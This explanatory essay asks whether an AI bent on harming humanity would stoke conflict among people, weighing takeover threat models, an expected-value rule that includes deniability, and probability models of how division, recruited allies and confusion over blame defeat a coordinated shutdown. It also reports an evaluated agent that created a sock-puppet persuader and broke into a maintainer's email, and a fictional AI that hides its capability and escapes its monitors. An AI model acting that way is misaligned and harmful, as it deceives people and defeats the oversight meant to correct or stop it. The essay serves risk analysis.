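# Whether an AI That Wanted to Harm Humanity Would Try to Turn People Against One Another

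## What the question asks and the ideas needed to answer it

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether an AI system that set out to harm humanity would attack people itself or try to turn them against one another. Some expect that a system too weak to defeat humanity openly would get people to fight each other. Others argue that a strong system would not need to, that a human war would also endanger the AI, or that AI is more likely to divide people by accident than through anyone's plan.

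Suppose a company runs an AI system on its own servers and lets it use the internet. The company doesn't know that the system has an aim it can reach only by doing people great harm. The system could act directly, for instance by breaking into the computers that run a power grid or by helping to make a weapon. It could worsen a quarrel people already have until they fight. Or it could keep doing its job and wait.

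A *misaligned AI* is a system whose aims differ from what its makers and users intend. A *hostile AI* is a misaligned AI that tries to harm or overpower humanity, either as its goal or as a means to another goal. A *direct route* is a plan in which the AI itself disables or kills people. A *division strategy* is a plan to start or worsen conflict among people, either alone or as preparation for a direct route.

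An AI can "want" to harm humanity without hatred or any other feeling. It only has to aim at that harm in the sense the blogger Holden Karnofsky describes in Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*. He says that a system aims at something when its calculations, choices and plans select for a particular state of the world. The chess computer Deep Blue aimed at checkmate in this sense, because it was more likely to make a move that better fitted a plan leading to checkmate.

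### Three motives

An AI might pursue harm as a goal in itself. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) warns that malicious actors could deliberately give an autonomous AI undesirable goals, and that well-meaning developers could do so by accident. Some language models have said they want to harm people, though there are serious doubts that any AI would come to have harm as a settled aim. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humankind: an objective of extinction, control of the physical systems that pose the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to carry on once society has collapsed. His team asked only whether such an attempt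 could succeed, not whether any AI would make one.

A different AI might seek power and treat harm as a means to it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives an example in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013). A robot's only goal is to play and win chess. It can't play if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that. If it expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop him permanently. Nothing in its goal counts against murder, so it kills him. The robot bears him no malice and would not have harmed him if he hadn't tried to unplug it.

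An AI may also be indifferent to people and harm them as a side effect. For example, a system with the goal of maximising the hours people spend watching videos might fill their screens with quarrels because quarrels hold their attention. The difference from the chess robot is that this plan would still work without the harm. The video system would do just as well if its viewers watched the quarrels and stayed good friends, whereas the robot's plan fails if its owner remains free to pull the plug. The video system is misaligned but not hostile, because it causes conflict without using it as a strategy.

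An AI that values harm and one that seeks power would value the same event very differently. Suppose a riot kills forty people and changes nothing else. The harm-valuing AI would count this as a partial success, but the power-seeking AI would gain nothing, and would be worse off if investigators traced the riot back to it. The difference is larger for a war between two states, because the harm-valuing AI could count every death as a gain, while the power-seeking AI would gain only to the extent that the war brought it closer to control.

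Whether a war would serve an AI that wanted only to harm humanity depends on whether its aim can be partly achieved. If the AI wanted as many deaths as possible, any war would help. If it wanted nothing less than extinction, a war would help only as a step, and probably an insufficient one. Vermeer's team judged that even launching all of the world's 12,000-odd nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild.

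### Why different aims can favour the same means

Most writing on hostile AI concerns AI that seeks power, and it relies on the idea of *instrumental reasoning*, which means choosing an action only because it helps reach another goal. People do this when they save money without caring about money itself.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies, including protecting themselves and acquiring resources. He called them "drives", meaning tendencies that would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. The argument starts from *expected utility*. An agent scores each possible outcome by how well it serves the agent's goal, weights the scores by how likely each action makes those outcomes, and takes the action with the highest total. An agent with almost any goal therefore has a reason to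 keep operating and to get more space, time, energy and matter. In a March 2008 talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, added that in getting those resources "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses, which he developed further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better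 reasoning, better technology and more resources.

By the same reasoning, an agent would seek freedom from interference. Even an agent that only calculates pi has a reason, in many situations, to eliminate potential threats to itself, and Bostrom notes that "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Giving an agent a modest goal offers limited protection. An agent that has to make just 32 paperclips could gather resources forever to keep checking that it has made 32, as long as checking didn't require it to give up anything it valued.

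The instrumental convergence thesis predicts less than its popularity suggests, and Bostrom himself says that it does not make specific actions predictable. It gives an AI a reason to keep people from stopping it, but the AI could do that by killing them, deceiving them, setting them against each other, or being so useful that nobody tries to turn it off.

The philosopher David Thorstad goes further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), separating three claims that writers often treat as one: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but this does not mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

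Thorstad also tests the formal version of the argument. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent tends to do best by keeping its options open. Shutdown closes every option, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, that an agent can enter and never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to enter it and stay there. So either designers have an easy fix for the danger, or we can learn little about what a sophisticated agent would do by counting its options.

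This is a good objection to the belief that AI is dangerous by default. It helps less in predicting how a hostile AI would behave, since the question about division assumes the AI already has a harmful aim. Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, offers a more useful analysis of that behavior.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats power as the range of results that an agent can bring about. Each strategy open to the agent yields a *lottery*, a set of probabilities over final outcomes. Suppose that position A offers every lottery that position B offers, and some others. Then the best lottery in A is at least as good as the best in B, whatever the agent's goals:

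max u(A) ≥ max u(B), for every utility function u.

So far the convergence thesis holds, but real choices nearly always open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. The kind of power an agent wants depends on its goals. If it finds most outcomes nearly perfect, it will want the power to prevent the few terrible ones, whereas an agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless will want the power to bring about the few good ones. This problem applies to the choice between attacking a power grid and stirring up a civil war, because each leaves open some possibilities that the other closes.

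Tarsney allows one large exception. Almost every such agent would seek the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, unless its prospects were already very good or trying would require a very large sacrifice. In a world of many rival powers, where no agent can hope for that much power, we may learn relatively little from convergence. Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, which is roughly the position of a hostile AI and the people it threatens.

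### Levels and uses of conflict

*Social conflict* means hostility between human groups. Political polarisation is the lowest level, civil violence (from riots to civil war) is the next, and war between states is the highest. Political polarisation includes *affective polarisation*, which is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side, as distinct from disagreement about policy.

A hostile AI could use any of these in two ways. The conflict might be the harm it wants, or it might prepare a direct route by weakening the *coordinated response*, the joint human action that would detect, restrain or shut down the AI. Polarisation kills few people by itself, so it would be useful to such an AI almost entirely as preparation. A war could serve either purpose. For an AI that seeks only power, conflict would be useful only as preparation.

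An AI could turn people against one another while allied with some of them. Bengio and colleagues expect that AI systems with undesirable goals could win people's trust, influence key decision-makers and form coalitions with human actors. An AI that helped one faction in order to deepen that faction's fight with another would be following a division strategy.

A plan's chance of success also depends on which level it has to reach. Suppose an AI has an even chance of making a country's polarisation worse, and that such a worsening leads to civil violence one time in twenty. A plan that needs only the worse polarisation would succeed half the time, while one that needs the violence would succeed one time in forty.

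### A rule for comparing plans

Tarsney leaves open what he considers the most interesting calculation, which is how probable it is that an AI would seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would cost it dearly. A simple rule makes that trade-off visible:

**expected value = s × G − d × L**

Here *s* is the chance that the plan succeeds, and *G* is what success is worth to the AI. *d* is the chance that people discover the plan first, and *L* is what the AI loses if they do, for example by being shut down. A plan that fails unnoticed scores zero, and so does doing nothing for now. A plan is therefore worth trying only if *s* × *G* is greater than *d* × *L*, and among such plans the AI prefers the one with the highest score.

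The invented figures below put full control of the world at 100 and discovery at a loss of 50.

| Plan | s | G | d | L | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack by a weak AI that seeks power | 0.05 | 100 | 0.6 | 50 | −25 |
| Provoking civil violence, for an AI that values harm | 0.3 | 20 | 0.1 | 50 | +1 |
| Provoking civil violence, for an AI that seeks power | 0.3 | 5 | 0.1 | 50 | −3.5 |
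| Doing nothing for now | | | | | 0 |

The two rows on civil violence describe the same plan with the same odds. The AI that values harm gains 20 from the violence itself, so it provokes the violence. The AI that seeks power gains only 5, assuming the violence would raise its chance of later winning full control by five percentage points, so it waits. If the chance of discovery falls from 0.1 to 0.02, however, the power-seeking AI's score rises to +0.5, enough for it to act. Its choice therefore depends heavily on *deniability*, the difficulty of proving that the AI caused an event.

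The rule is a simplification. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller framework in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, where he compares an AI's best "rogue" option with its best alternative. He considers the chance of success, how much the AI would gain and how averse it is to failure, as the rule does. He also considers what the AI would have to do along the way, since it might have inhibitions about lying or killing even if it liked the result, and how satisfied it would be if it simply behaved. If an AI does well by cooperating, a rogue option with an expected value just above zero is not enough to make going rogue the better choice.

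The rule also treats a one-in-a-hundred chance of 100 as equal to a certain 1, but an AI with a different attitude to risk would not. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that even a misaligned one would prefer a likely payment for cooperating to an unlikely victory. It recommends constant absolute risk aversion, which limits how much any quantity of resources can be worth to the AI. Once a payment is worth nearly that much, gaining a whole planet would add hardly anything, so the AI's choice depends almost entirely on how likely it is to be paid and how likely it is to win. The method stops working if the AI is nearly certain to win.

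The zero for waiting is the roughest figure. An AI that expects to become more capable, or to receive more access and trust, gains by waiting. But if it expects its makers to retrain or replace it next month, it may lose everything by waiting, and even a plan with a negative score could be its best option.

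## The case that a weaker AI would gain by dividing people

An AI that expects its makers to replace it next month can't wait to grow stronger, and it may be far too weak to beat humanity in an open fight. Such an AI might gain by dividing people. People could stop it if enough of them acted together, which is harder when they are fighting each other. The people fighting would also supply force that the AI lacks, and one side might become its ally if that side accepts help from anyone. Conflict would make the cause of any particular disaster harder to trace. Much of what the AI would do to start a conflict takes few resources and looks like ordinary politics.

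These steps aren't equally strong. The first depends on how many people have to agree before they can stop the AI, which might be one person or nearly everyone.

### How many people have to agree

A weak AI runs on computers that people own and can reach. The researcher Carl Shulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, that there are only so many giant server farms, which people can identify and could destroy. The AI stays exposed until it either has infrastructure that works without humans or controls human society. Shulman contrasted this early period with a later one, in which people have unknowingly built a robot industry and an automated military that the AIs control. The AIs can then stop taking orders, and would gain little from human quarrels. But he thought some AIs might act early anyway because of the risk of being replaced or discovered.

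Suppose that copies of an AI are running in data centres around the world, and that ten governments and companies must each decide whether to help shut them down. Seven are enough. If each actor helps with probability *p*, and their choices are independent, the chance of success is

**P(at least 7 of 10) = Σ C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 7, 8, 9, 10**

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* actors out of ten. With *p* = 0.9 the shutdown succeeds 98.7% of the time. With *p* = 0.6 it succeeds 38.2% of the time. The AI hasn't won anyone over in the second case. Each actor is still more likely than not to help, but ten moderate doubts add up to a probable failure.

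But division barely helps the AI if any one of the ten can shut it down alone. Even if each has only a 0.6 chance of acting, the chance that all ten fail to act is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in ten thousand. A system that runs in a single data centre is roughly in this position if its maker, the owner of the building and the local government can each switch it off. At the other extreme, all ten may have to act, because one government that shelters a copy could undo the work of the rest. The shutdown then fails about two times in three even if each has a 0.9 chance of acting, before the AI has divided anybody. Division helps the AI most between these extremes, when it has spread beyond the reach of any single owner but a broad coalition could still stop it.

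Real governments and companies don't decide independently. They read the same intelligence, copy their allies and make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all ten make the same decision, and the chance of a shutdown is *p* no matter how many have to act.

| How many must act | Independent, p = 0.9 | Independent, p = 0.6 | All alike, p = 0.9 | All alike, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90% | 60% |
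| 7 | 98.7% | 38.2% | 90% | 60% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 0.6% | 90% | 60% |

When seven of the ten people must act, this correlation lowers the group's chance of success if each person is already likely to help, and raises it if each is wavering. When one person is enough, the correlation only lowers that chance, because the other nine no longer serve as backups. An AI facing many potential opponents, any of whom could stop it, would therefore do better to spread one falsehood that they all believe than to set them against each other.

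A milder correlation gives a result in between. Suppose that half the time a false story circulates and cuts every actor's probability of helping from 0.9 to 0.3. The average is still 0.6, but a shutdown that needs seven actors now succeeds about 50% of the time, up from 38.2%, because it almost always succeeds when the story doesn't circulate.

Hostile blocs produce the opposite pattern. If the ten actors form two blocs of five, and each bloc refuses whatever the other supports, exactly five will always be willing to act, so a majority of seven will never form. This is the pattern to expect from severe polarisation, in which people agree more with their own side and less with the other. It is the best pattern for an AI that only a large majority could stop, but it would not help an AI that any single actor could stop, because five are always willing to act.

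### Distrust and temptation

So far each actor's willingness has been a fixed number, but actors also respond to what they expect from each other. Lawyers and social scientists have studied how an outsider can exploit this. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) argues that the maxim covers several related ideas with different mechanisms. The paper sorts these mechanisms using two standard games, the stag hunt and the indefinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma, and describes the role of third parties. In both games, everyone would be better off cooperating, but each player also has a reason not to, which is safety in the stag hunt and short-run gain in the prisoners' dilemma.

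In a stag hunt, two hunters who go after the stag together each get a meal worth, for example, 10, and one who goes after it alone gets nothing. Either can catch a hare without help, and a hare is worth 3. A hunter who thinks the other will turn up with probability *t* should go for the stag if 10*t* is more than 3. Someone who wants the hunt to fail can make it fail by convincing each hunter that the chance of the other turning up is below 0.3, without changing what either of them wants.

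The same trap could make the ten-actor example much worse. Suppose an actor that joins a failed shutdown ends up worse off than if it had stayed out, so it joins only if it thinks the attempt will probably succeed. It needs at least six of the other nine to join too. If it expects each of them to join with probability 0.9, the chance of getting six or more is 99.2%, so it joins. At 0.6, the chance is only 48.3%, so it stays out. All ten reason the same way, so nobody joins, and the loss of trust cuts the chance of success to zero rather than to 38.2%, as it first seemed.

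The prisoners' dilemma is different because the players are tempted to cheat each other. Suppose two partners each earn 3 in every round in which both cooperate, and 1 in every round after cooperation has collapsed. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 5 in that round, but the partner never cooperates again. Cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. If a third party offers one player a one-off bribe of 2 for cheating, that chance must be at least (7 − 3)/(7 − 1), or two thirds. The bribe therefore ends cooperation between partners whose chance of another round is between one half and two thirds, even though only one of them receives it.

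How to resist division depends on whether the response to a hostile AI is more like a stag hunt or a prisoners' dilemma. Governments that all believed an AI would kill everyone would be close to a stag hunt, and they would mainly need ways to check each other's intentions. A company that earns billions from the AI is closer to a prisoners' dilemma, because it may fully understand the other actors and still prefer that they make the sacrifices.

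### Allies who supply the force

An AI can also win actors away from the coalition. If one of the ten sides with the AI and the other nine each help with probability 0.9, the chance that at least seven will help falls from 98.7% to 94.7%. With two allies it is 81.3%, and with three it is 47.8%. With only four allies, the AI can block the shutdown even if the other six all help.

Shulman suggested that the AI might be joined by countries that are behind in AI or on bad terms with the leading powers, since they might give a great deal for the most advanced systems. An AI that had escaped its makers' control could copy itself off their computers and offer to work for such a government in exchange for buildings, workers and protection. The government could check some of the benefits at once. The AI could also say that a rival would accept the deal if this government refused.

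Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, and hoped that even China or Russia would refuse. But he could imagine the AI posing as a human group that wanted to rent servers. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments, including that it had no quarrel with humanity and would treat its partners better afterwards. He added that a leader who refused would still have to worry that others might accept. As in the prisoners' dilemma, each government might prefer that nobody deal with the AI, but fear most being the only one to refuse.

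The allies would bring soldiers, factories and legal authority, none of which a computer program has. Shulman thought it plausible that much of the work of subjugating humanity would be done by "human factions trying to navigate things for themselves". He cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which Hernán Cortés relied heavily on local allies, as Francisco Pizarro did soon afterwards in Peru. An AI could manage without a large coalition if it gave a small ally an advantage comparable to that of the American military in the opening stages of the two Iraq wars. Shulman recalled that American forces inflicted losses of something like 100 to 1, largely because their weapons were accurate.

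This is a good argument about bargaining, but it fits a weak AI less well than it appears to. Shulman was describing systems with enormous intellectual resources, a technology worth perhaps as much as the planet, and the ability to threaten nations. An AI without these has much less to offer. A government would be unlikely to risk war with its neighbours to shelter a system no better than one it could rent. The argument therefore applies only to an AI that still needs protection but is strong enough to be worth protecting, and nobody knows how long a developing system would stay in that range.

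An AI could also gain an ally without dividing people. A state could host it quietly for profit without fighting anyone, and that alone would block a joint shutdown. If the AI did push its ally into a conflict, the ally's enemies would have a strong reason to investigate the source of the ally's new abilities. Shulman was also cautious about mass persuasion. When Patel suggested that a superhuman chatbot could destroy a country's morale with propaganda, Shulman answered that this was no "magic weapon", that people resist persuasion a good deal, and that it might be decisive only in combination with other tools.

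### Confusion about who is to blame

Even people who trust each other can fail to respond to an AI because they don't know what they are responding to. Paul Christiano combined this point with the argument about allies in the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto on 9 to 11 November 2026. Christiano led work at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does similar work. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when he gave the lectures. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* has recordings of all three evenings, including the second, "Staying in control of self-improving AI", on 10 November.

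That evening, Christiano said that an AI working against a company or a government could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He then imagined a government taking dramatic action to shut AI down or reassert control. In that scenario, the AI could create confusion about what was happening, and a person on the street couldn't tell whether AI had caused the problem or a government or technology company was abusing AI.

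To stop a dangerous AI, a government might seize data centres or cut off networks, but it might do the same to silence its opponents. People who already distrust the government would therefore have some reason to resist these measures. The AI would only have to keep enough people unsure of its guilt for long enough. Existing hostility would help, because each side would tend to suspect whoever it already disliked.

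In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quoted Christiano putting the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. In an interview published days later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He also doubted that governance was mature enough for people to notice when things began to go wrong and respond properly. These estimates cover takeover by any route, so they don't measure how likely an AI is to choose division.

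Christiano's earlier account of takeover hardly depended on dividing people. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), a deliberately non-technical talk, describes a world in which AI systems run factories, write most code, fight wars and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, while few people understand the most important activities. Christiano said a single AI might scheme to outmanoeuvre people, but he thought the likelier danger was many systems failing at once, including those that people relied on to catch the failure. People in that world are confused because they have handed over so much work, whether or not any AI has tried to confuse them, and they could lose even if they were entirely united.

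The lectures did include a real case in which an AI manipulated someone who stood in its way. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano described an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute of an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When the software's maintainers became an obstacle, it created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into a maintainer's email.

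The agent invented one supporter to put pressure on one person, but it didn't start a quarrel between people. It was trying to finish a task and showed no sign of wishing anyone harm. Still, it found on its own that a seemingly independent person can help persuade someone who is in the way, which is a small part of what a strategy of dividing people would require.

### Cheap acts that resemble politics

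An AI that attacks a power grid leaves evidence, and investigators will look for the attacker. An AI that spreads a rumour, flatters a faction or pays for a campaign is harder to notice, because thousands of people do the same things every day. If the rumour fails, the AI loses little. If somebody exposes it, they may blame a political party, a foreign state or a prankster. Under the earlier rule for comparing plans, dividing people can be worth trying even if it rarely works, because both the chance that people discover the AI and its loss if one act comes to light may be small.

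An AI could also make many such attempts and stop when the results looked bad. It would not need to invent disputes, because people already have many. Shulman noted that rival powers might race to build AI-run industries and armies out of mutual distrust, taking risks they would all prefer to avoid. An AI that benefited from this race might only have to sustain the distrust.

But easy acts usually have small effects, and the AI might need many of them. If each has an independent 1% chance of exposing the AI, 200 acts expose it with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. At 0.1% per act, the probability is 18%. The plan is therefore deniable only if each act is extremely unlikely to expose the AI, or if discovering one act doesn't lead investigators to the others. Causing more serious conflict also requires more conspicuous acts. Lying about a local politician takes little effort, but an AI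 that set out to start a war between great powers, as one does in Joshua Clymer's fictional account of an AI takeover, would have to deceive people whose job is to detect such deception.

### Park and Tegmark's model of a divided movement

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, by Park and Tegmark (2023) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the closest thing to a formal theory of this. They asked why people whose livelihoods AI threatens don't unite against it. The threat in their model is a group of people and companies, called the AI replacement movement, that wants to deploy AI without restriction. A pro-human movement opposes it and wants to limit AI to uses that help workers without replacing them. Park and Tegmark don't extend the model to a hostile AI.

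The first half of the model is a war fought one battle at a time, and each result moves the front one step. The pro-human movement has *m* parts and its opponent has *n*. The movement wins the war once it has won *n* more battles than it has lost, and it loses once it has lost *m* more than it has won. Mathematicians call this the gambler's ruin problem, after a gambler who keeps betting until he has either everything or nothing.

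Splitting up has one advantage, since a movement with more parts can survive more defeats. But it also spreads the same total strength more thinly. Let *k* be the opponent's total strength divided by the movement's. In the basic version, the movement's odds in each battle are the strength of one of its parts to the strength of one of the opponent's, which comes to *n* to *km*. Writing *x* for *km*/*n*, the movement's chance of winning the war is

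**w(m) = (1 − xᵐ) / (1 − xᵐ⁺ⁿ)**

or *m*/(*m* + *n*) if *x* is exactly 1. Park and Tegmark prove that if the opponent is strong enough, this chance is highest when the movement is completely united, and falls towards zero as the number of parts grows. The figures below apply the formula to an opponent with a single part, as a lone AI might be.

| Parts in the movement | Opponent a quarter as strong | Equally strong | Four times as strong |
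|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 86% | 43% | 12% |
| 3 | 85% | 33% | 8% |
| 5 | 73% | 20% | 5% |

In Park and Tegmark's model, people do better against the weakest AI when split into two groups than when united, so a very weak AI could help its opponents by dividing them. An AI four times as strong as its opponents would cut their chances of winning from 20% to 5% by splitting them into five groups. The model therefore doesn't support the idea that the weaker an AI is, the more it gains by dividing people. Strength includes morale and public support as well as material resources. Park and Tegmark also consider versions with more luck in each battle or an advantage for the defender.

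The second half of the model asks whether the parts will choose to merge. Each member would pay a cost *c* now. If the movement wins, the member receives a benefit *b* in every later period, discounted at a rate *r*, so a high *r* means caring little about the future. Everyone must agree, and any member can veto the merger. A member who compares the two expected payoffs will refuse to go from *m*₀ parts to a smaller number *m*₁ if

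**(b / c) × (w(m₁) − w(m₀)) / (eʳ − 1) < 1**

When the opponent is four times as strong, merging two parts into one raises a movement's chance of winning by 7.7 percentage points. A member agrees to the merger if the benefit per period is at least about two thirds of the cost when *r* is 0.05, or about eight and a half times the cost when *r* is 0.5.

Park and Tegmark use this inequality to derive five weaknesses that keep a movement divided. *Myopic* members care too little about the future. *Naive* members underestimate how much they would lose if defeated. *Collaborationists* expect to gain from the other side's victory, so they refuse to unite even if it requires no sacrifice. *Defeatists* think the opponent is too strong for unity to help, and *complacent* members think it is too weak for unity to be necessary. Both of these last groups expect uniting to make almost no difference to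 the outcome, so a hostile AI could keep people divided by appearing invincible to some and harmless to others.

As evidence, Park and Tegmark first quote AI-industry leaders, including Andrew Ng, a founder of the research group Google Brain, who compared worrying about AI to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". They suggest that such remarks could make people complacent, but acknowledge that they don't prove an intention to divide anybody. They then describe two corporate campaigns. Packaging companies and their associates created the anti-litter group Keep America Beautiful, which shifted responsibility for waste from producers to individuals. Plastics companies created the Council for Solid Waste Solutions to promote recycling, although scientists had warned industry executives in 1973 that recycling plastic was costly and sorting it was infeasible. Park and Tegmark argue that both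 campaigns separated environmentalists who wanted to deal with the rubbish from those who wanted less of it produced.

The military examples are Napoleon's Italian campaign of 1796 and 1797, the First Balkan War and a British offensive in North Africa during the Second World War. Napoleon, with 38,000 men, beat 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians by separating them and defeating the Piedmontese first. In North Africa, 36,000 British troops defeated 150,000 Italians whose positions were too far apart to support each other.

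These cases show that a divided force can lose to a smaller one, but they are much weaker evidence that an outsider can create the division. The Italian garrisons were too far apart but had no quarrel with each other. In the Balkans, the Ottoman Empire split its own armies while four separate states cooperated to defeat it. The corporate campaigns are more relevant because they were deliberate attempts to redirect the opposition, but nobody can say how strong the environmental movement would have been without them. Park and Tegmark chose examples that fit their theory and describe the support as preliminary. A proper test would also count attempts at division that failed or that united people instead.

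The model changes in two ways when the opponent is a hostile AI. First, the stakes are larger. If defeat means death, the benefit of winning is enormous compared with almost any sacrifice that joining requires, so a member that understands the situation will agree to unite even if it discounts the future heavily. Division would then have to rely on people who are mistaken about the danger or who expect the AI to reward them. Second, both sides in Park and Tegmark's war know who the enemy is, whereas a hostile AI may remain hidden. In that case, the parts of the movement can spend years fighting each other before any of them considers uniting against it.

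The veto also makes division easier in the model than it would often be in practice. If ten members each agree to act with probability 0.95, all ten agree only 60% of the time, and an AI can wreck the plan by turning the most easily swayed member. If any seven members are enough to act, the plan succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the AI has to turn four to stop it.

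## The case that a stronger AI would have no need to

An AI that could defeat all the world's governments together would gain little from turning them against one another. Several of the best-known writers on AI takeover have such a system in mind. They expect it to hide its aims, gather what it needs and then act too quickly for people to respond, even if they are united.

### Preparing in secret and then striking

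In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a scenario in which researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. Once it does most of that work, its abilities grow explosively until they far exceed any human's. It plans a takeover only after reaching that point. In the covert preparation phase, it makes a robust long-term plan and hides its intentions from the programmers so that they don't shut it down. In the overt implementation phase, it is capable enough to pursue its goals openly, and it may start by killing people to remove the opposition.

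Human quarrels matter little in this account because Bostrom's AI is already superintelligent when it begins to work against people. Even at that point, a few determined governments could not stop it.

*Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the same chapter for an online reading group, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI with the social manipulation superpower would therefore be more persuasive than all the world's governments, parties and advertisers put together. It would use this power to escape control, win support and encourage people to do what it wanted, and it could do so without making anyone fight.

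Such an AI could presumably start a war, but if it also had the other five powers, it would have easier ways to win. Bostrom allows, however, that AI systems might have very different skills, and one that was superb at persuasion but mediocre at engineering might find that division was its best plan. An AI with uneven abilities might also use its stronger skills to acquire the others. For example, one that was good at AI research could build itself better social skills.

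The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, expects conflict between people to play only a small part in an AI takeover. In *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, MIRI expects an artificial superintelligence to avoid causing any concern until it is confident that a first strike would succeed. Any visible action before then will probably be "to sow chaos or otherwise distract key actors". Conflict between people would then be a diversion before an attack that the AI carries out itself. MIRI also expects the AI to need human help only briefly, and thinks it could get that help by paying someone online to do a task without explaining its purpose.

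The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a hostile system might spend years or decades secretly accumulating resources, knowledge and subtle influence before acting openly. It could wait that long because it might never die.

### Winning by numbers

Bostrom's plan requires an AI far more intelligent than people. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI systems with roughly human abilities could also defeat humanity, because there could be so many of them.

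Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes much more computing power than running it. If training a system takes as much computing as running one copy for 300 million years, whoever trained it could use the same amount of computing to run 300 million copies for one year. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that the first system able to do any remote worker's job would arrive around 2036. He estimated that its makers could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, and equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the same hardware, so their number might soon reach billions.

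People could still switch off the servers, so Karnofsky argued that the AIs would first need a "headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories safely. They might recruit human allies by deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later, and have those allies rent the buildings. The headquarters would look like an ordinary human business to the authorities. Most of the AIs would behave well until it was ready, just as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are sure to fail.

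This account differs from Shulman's mainly in that the AIs supply the force themselves and use their allies for cover, whereas in Shulman's picture human factions do much of the fighting. Karnofsky expected some confusion to help the AIs. People might see that the headquarters was gathering resources and behaving badly without realising how large the threat was, and they might hesitate to attack it once it had weapons and allies. But the AIs in his account do not start any conflict to cause that hesitation.

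Karnofsky assumed that the AIs would coordinate with each other against people. He thought this reasonably likely if similar processes had produced them all, but he did not try to prove it. If many of the AIs remained loyal to their users, humanity would have its own hundreds of millions of digital workers. The hostile AIs would then face a coalition, and would have the same reasons as a weak AI to split it.

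### A takeover that depends on human cooperation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, devote three chapters of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a fictional AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Sable is an advanced model that a company tests overnight on hard mathematical problems. During the test, it begins to think in a way the company's safety monitors can't follow. It arranges its thoughts so that the next round of training will reinforce them, and after its release it steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching.

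Sable also hides how capable it is. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but chooses not to. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants", in a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

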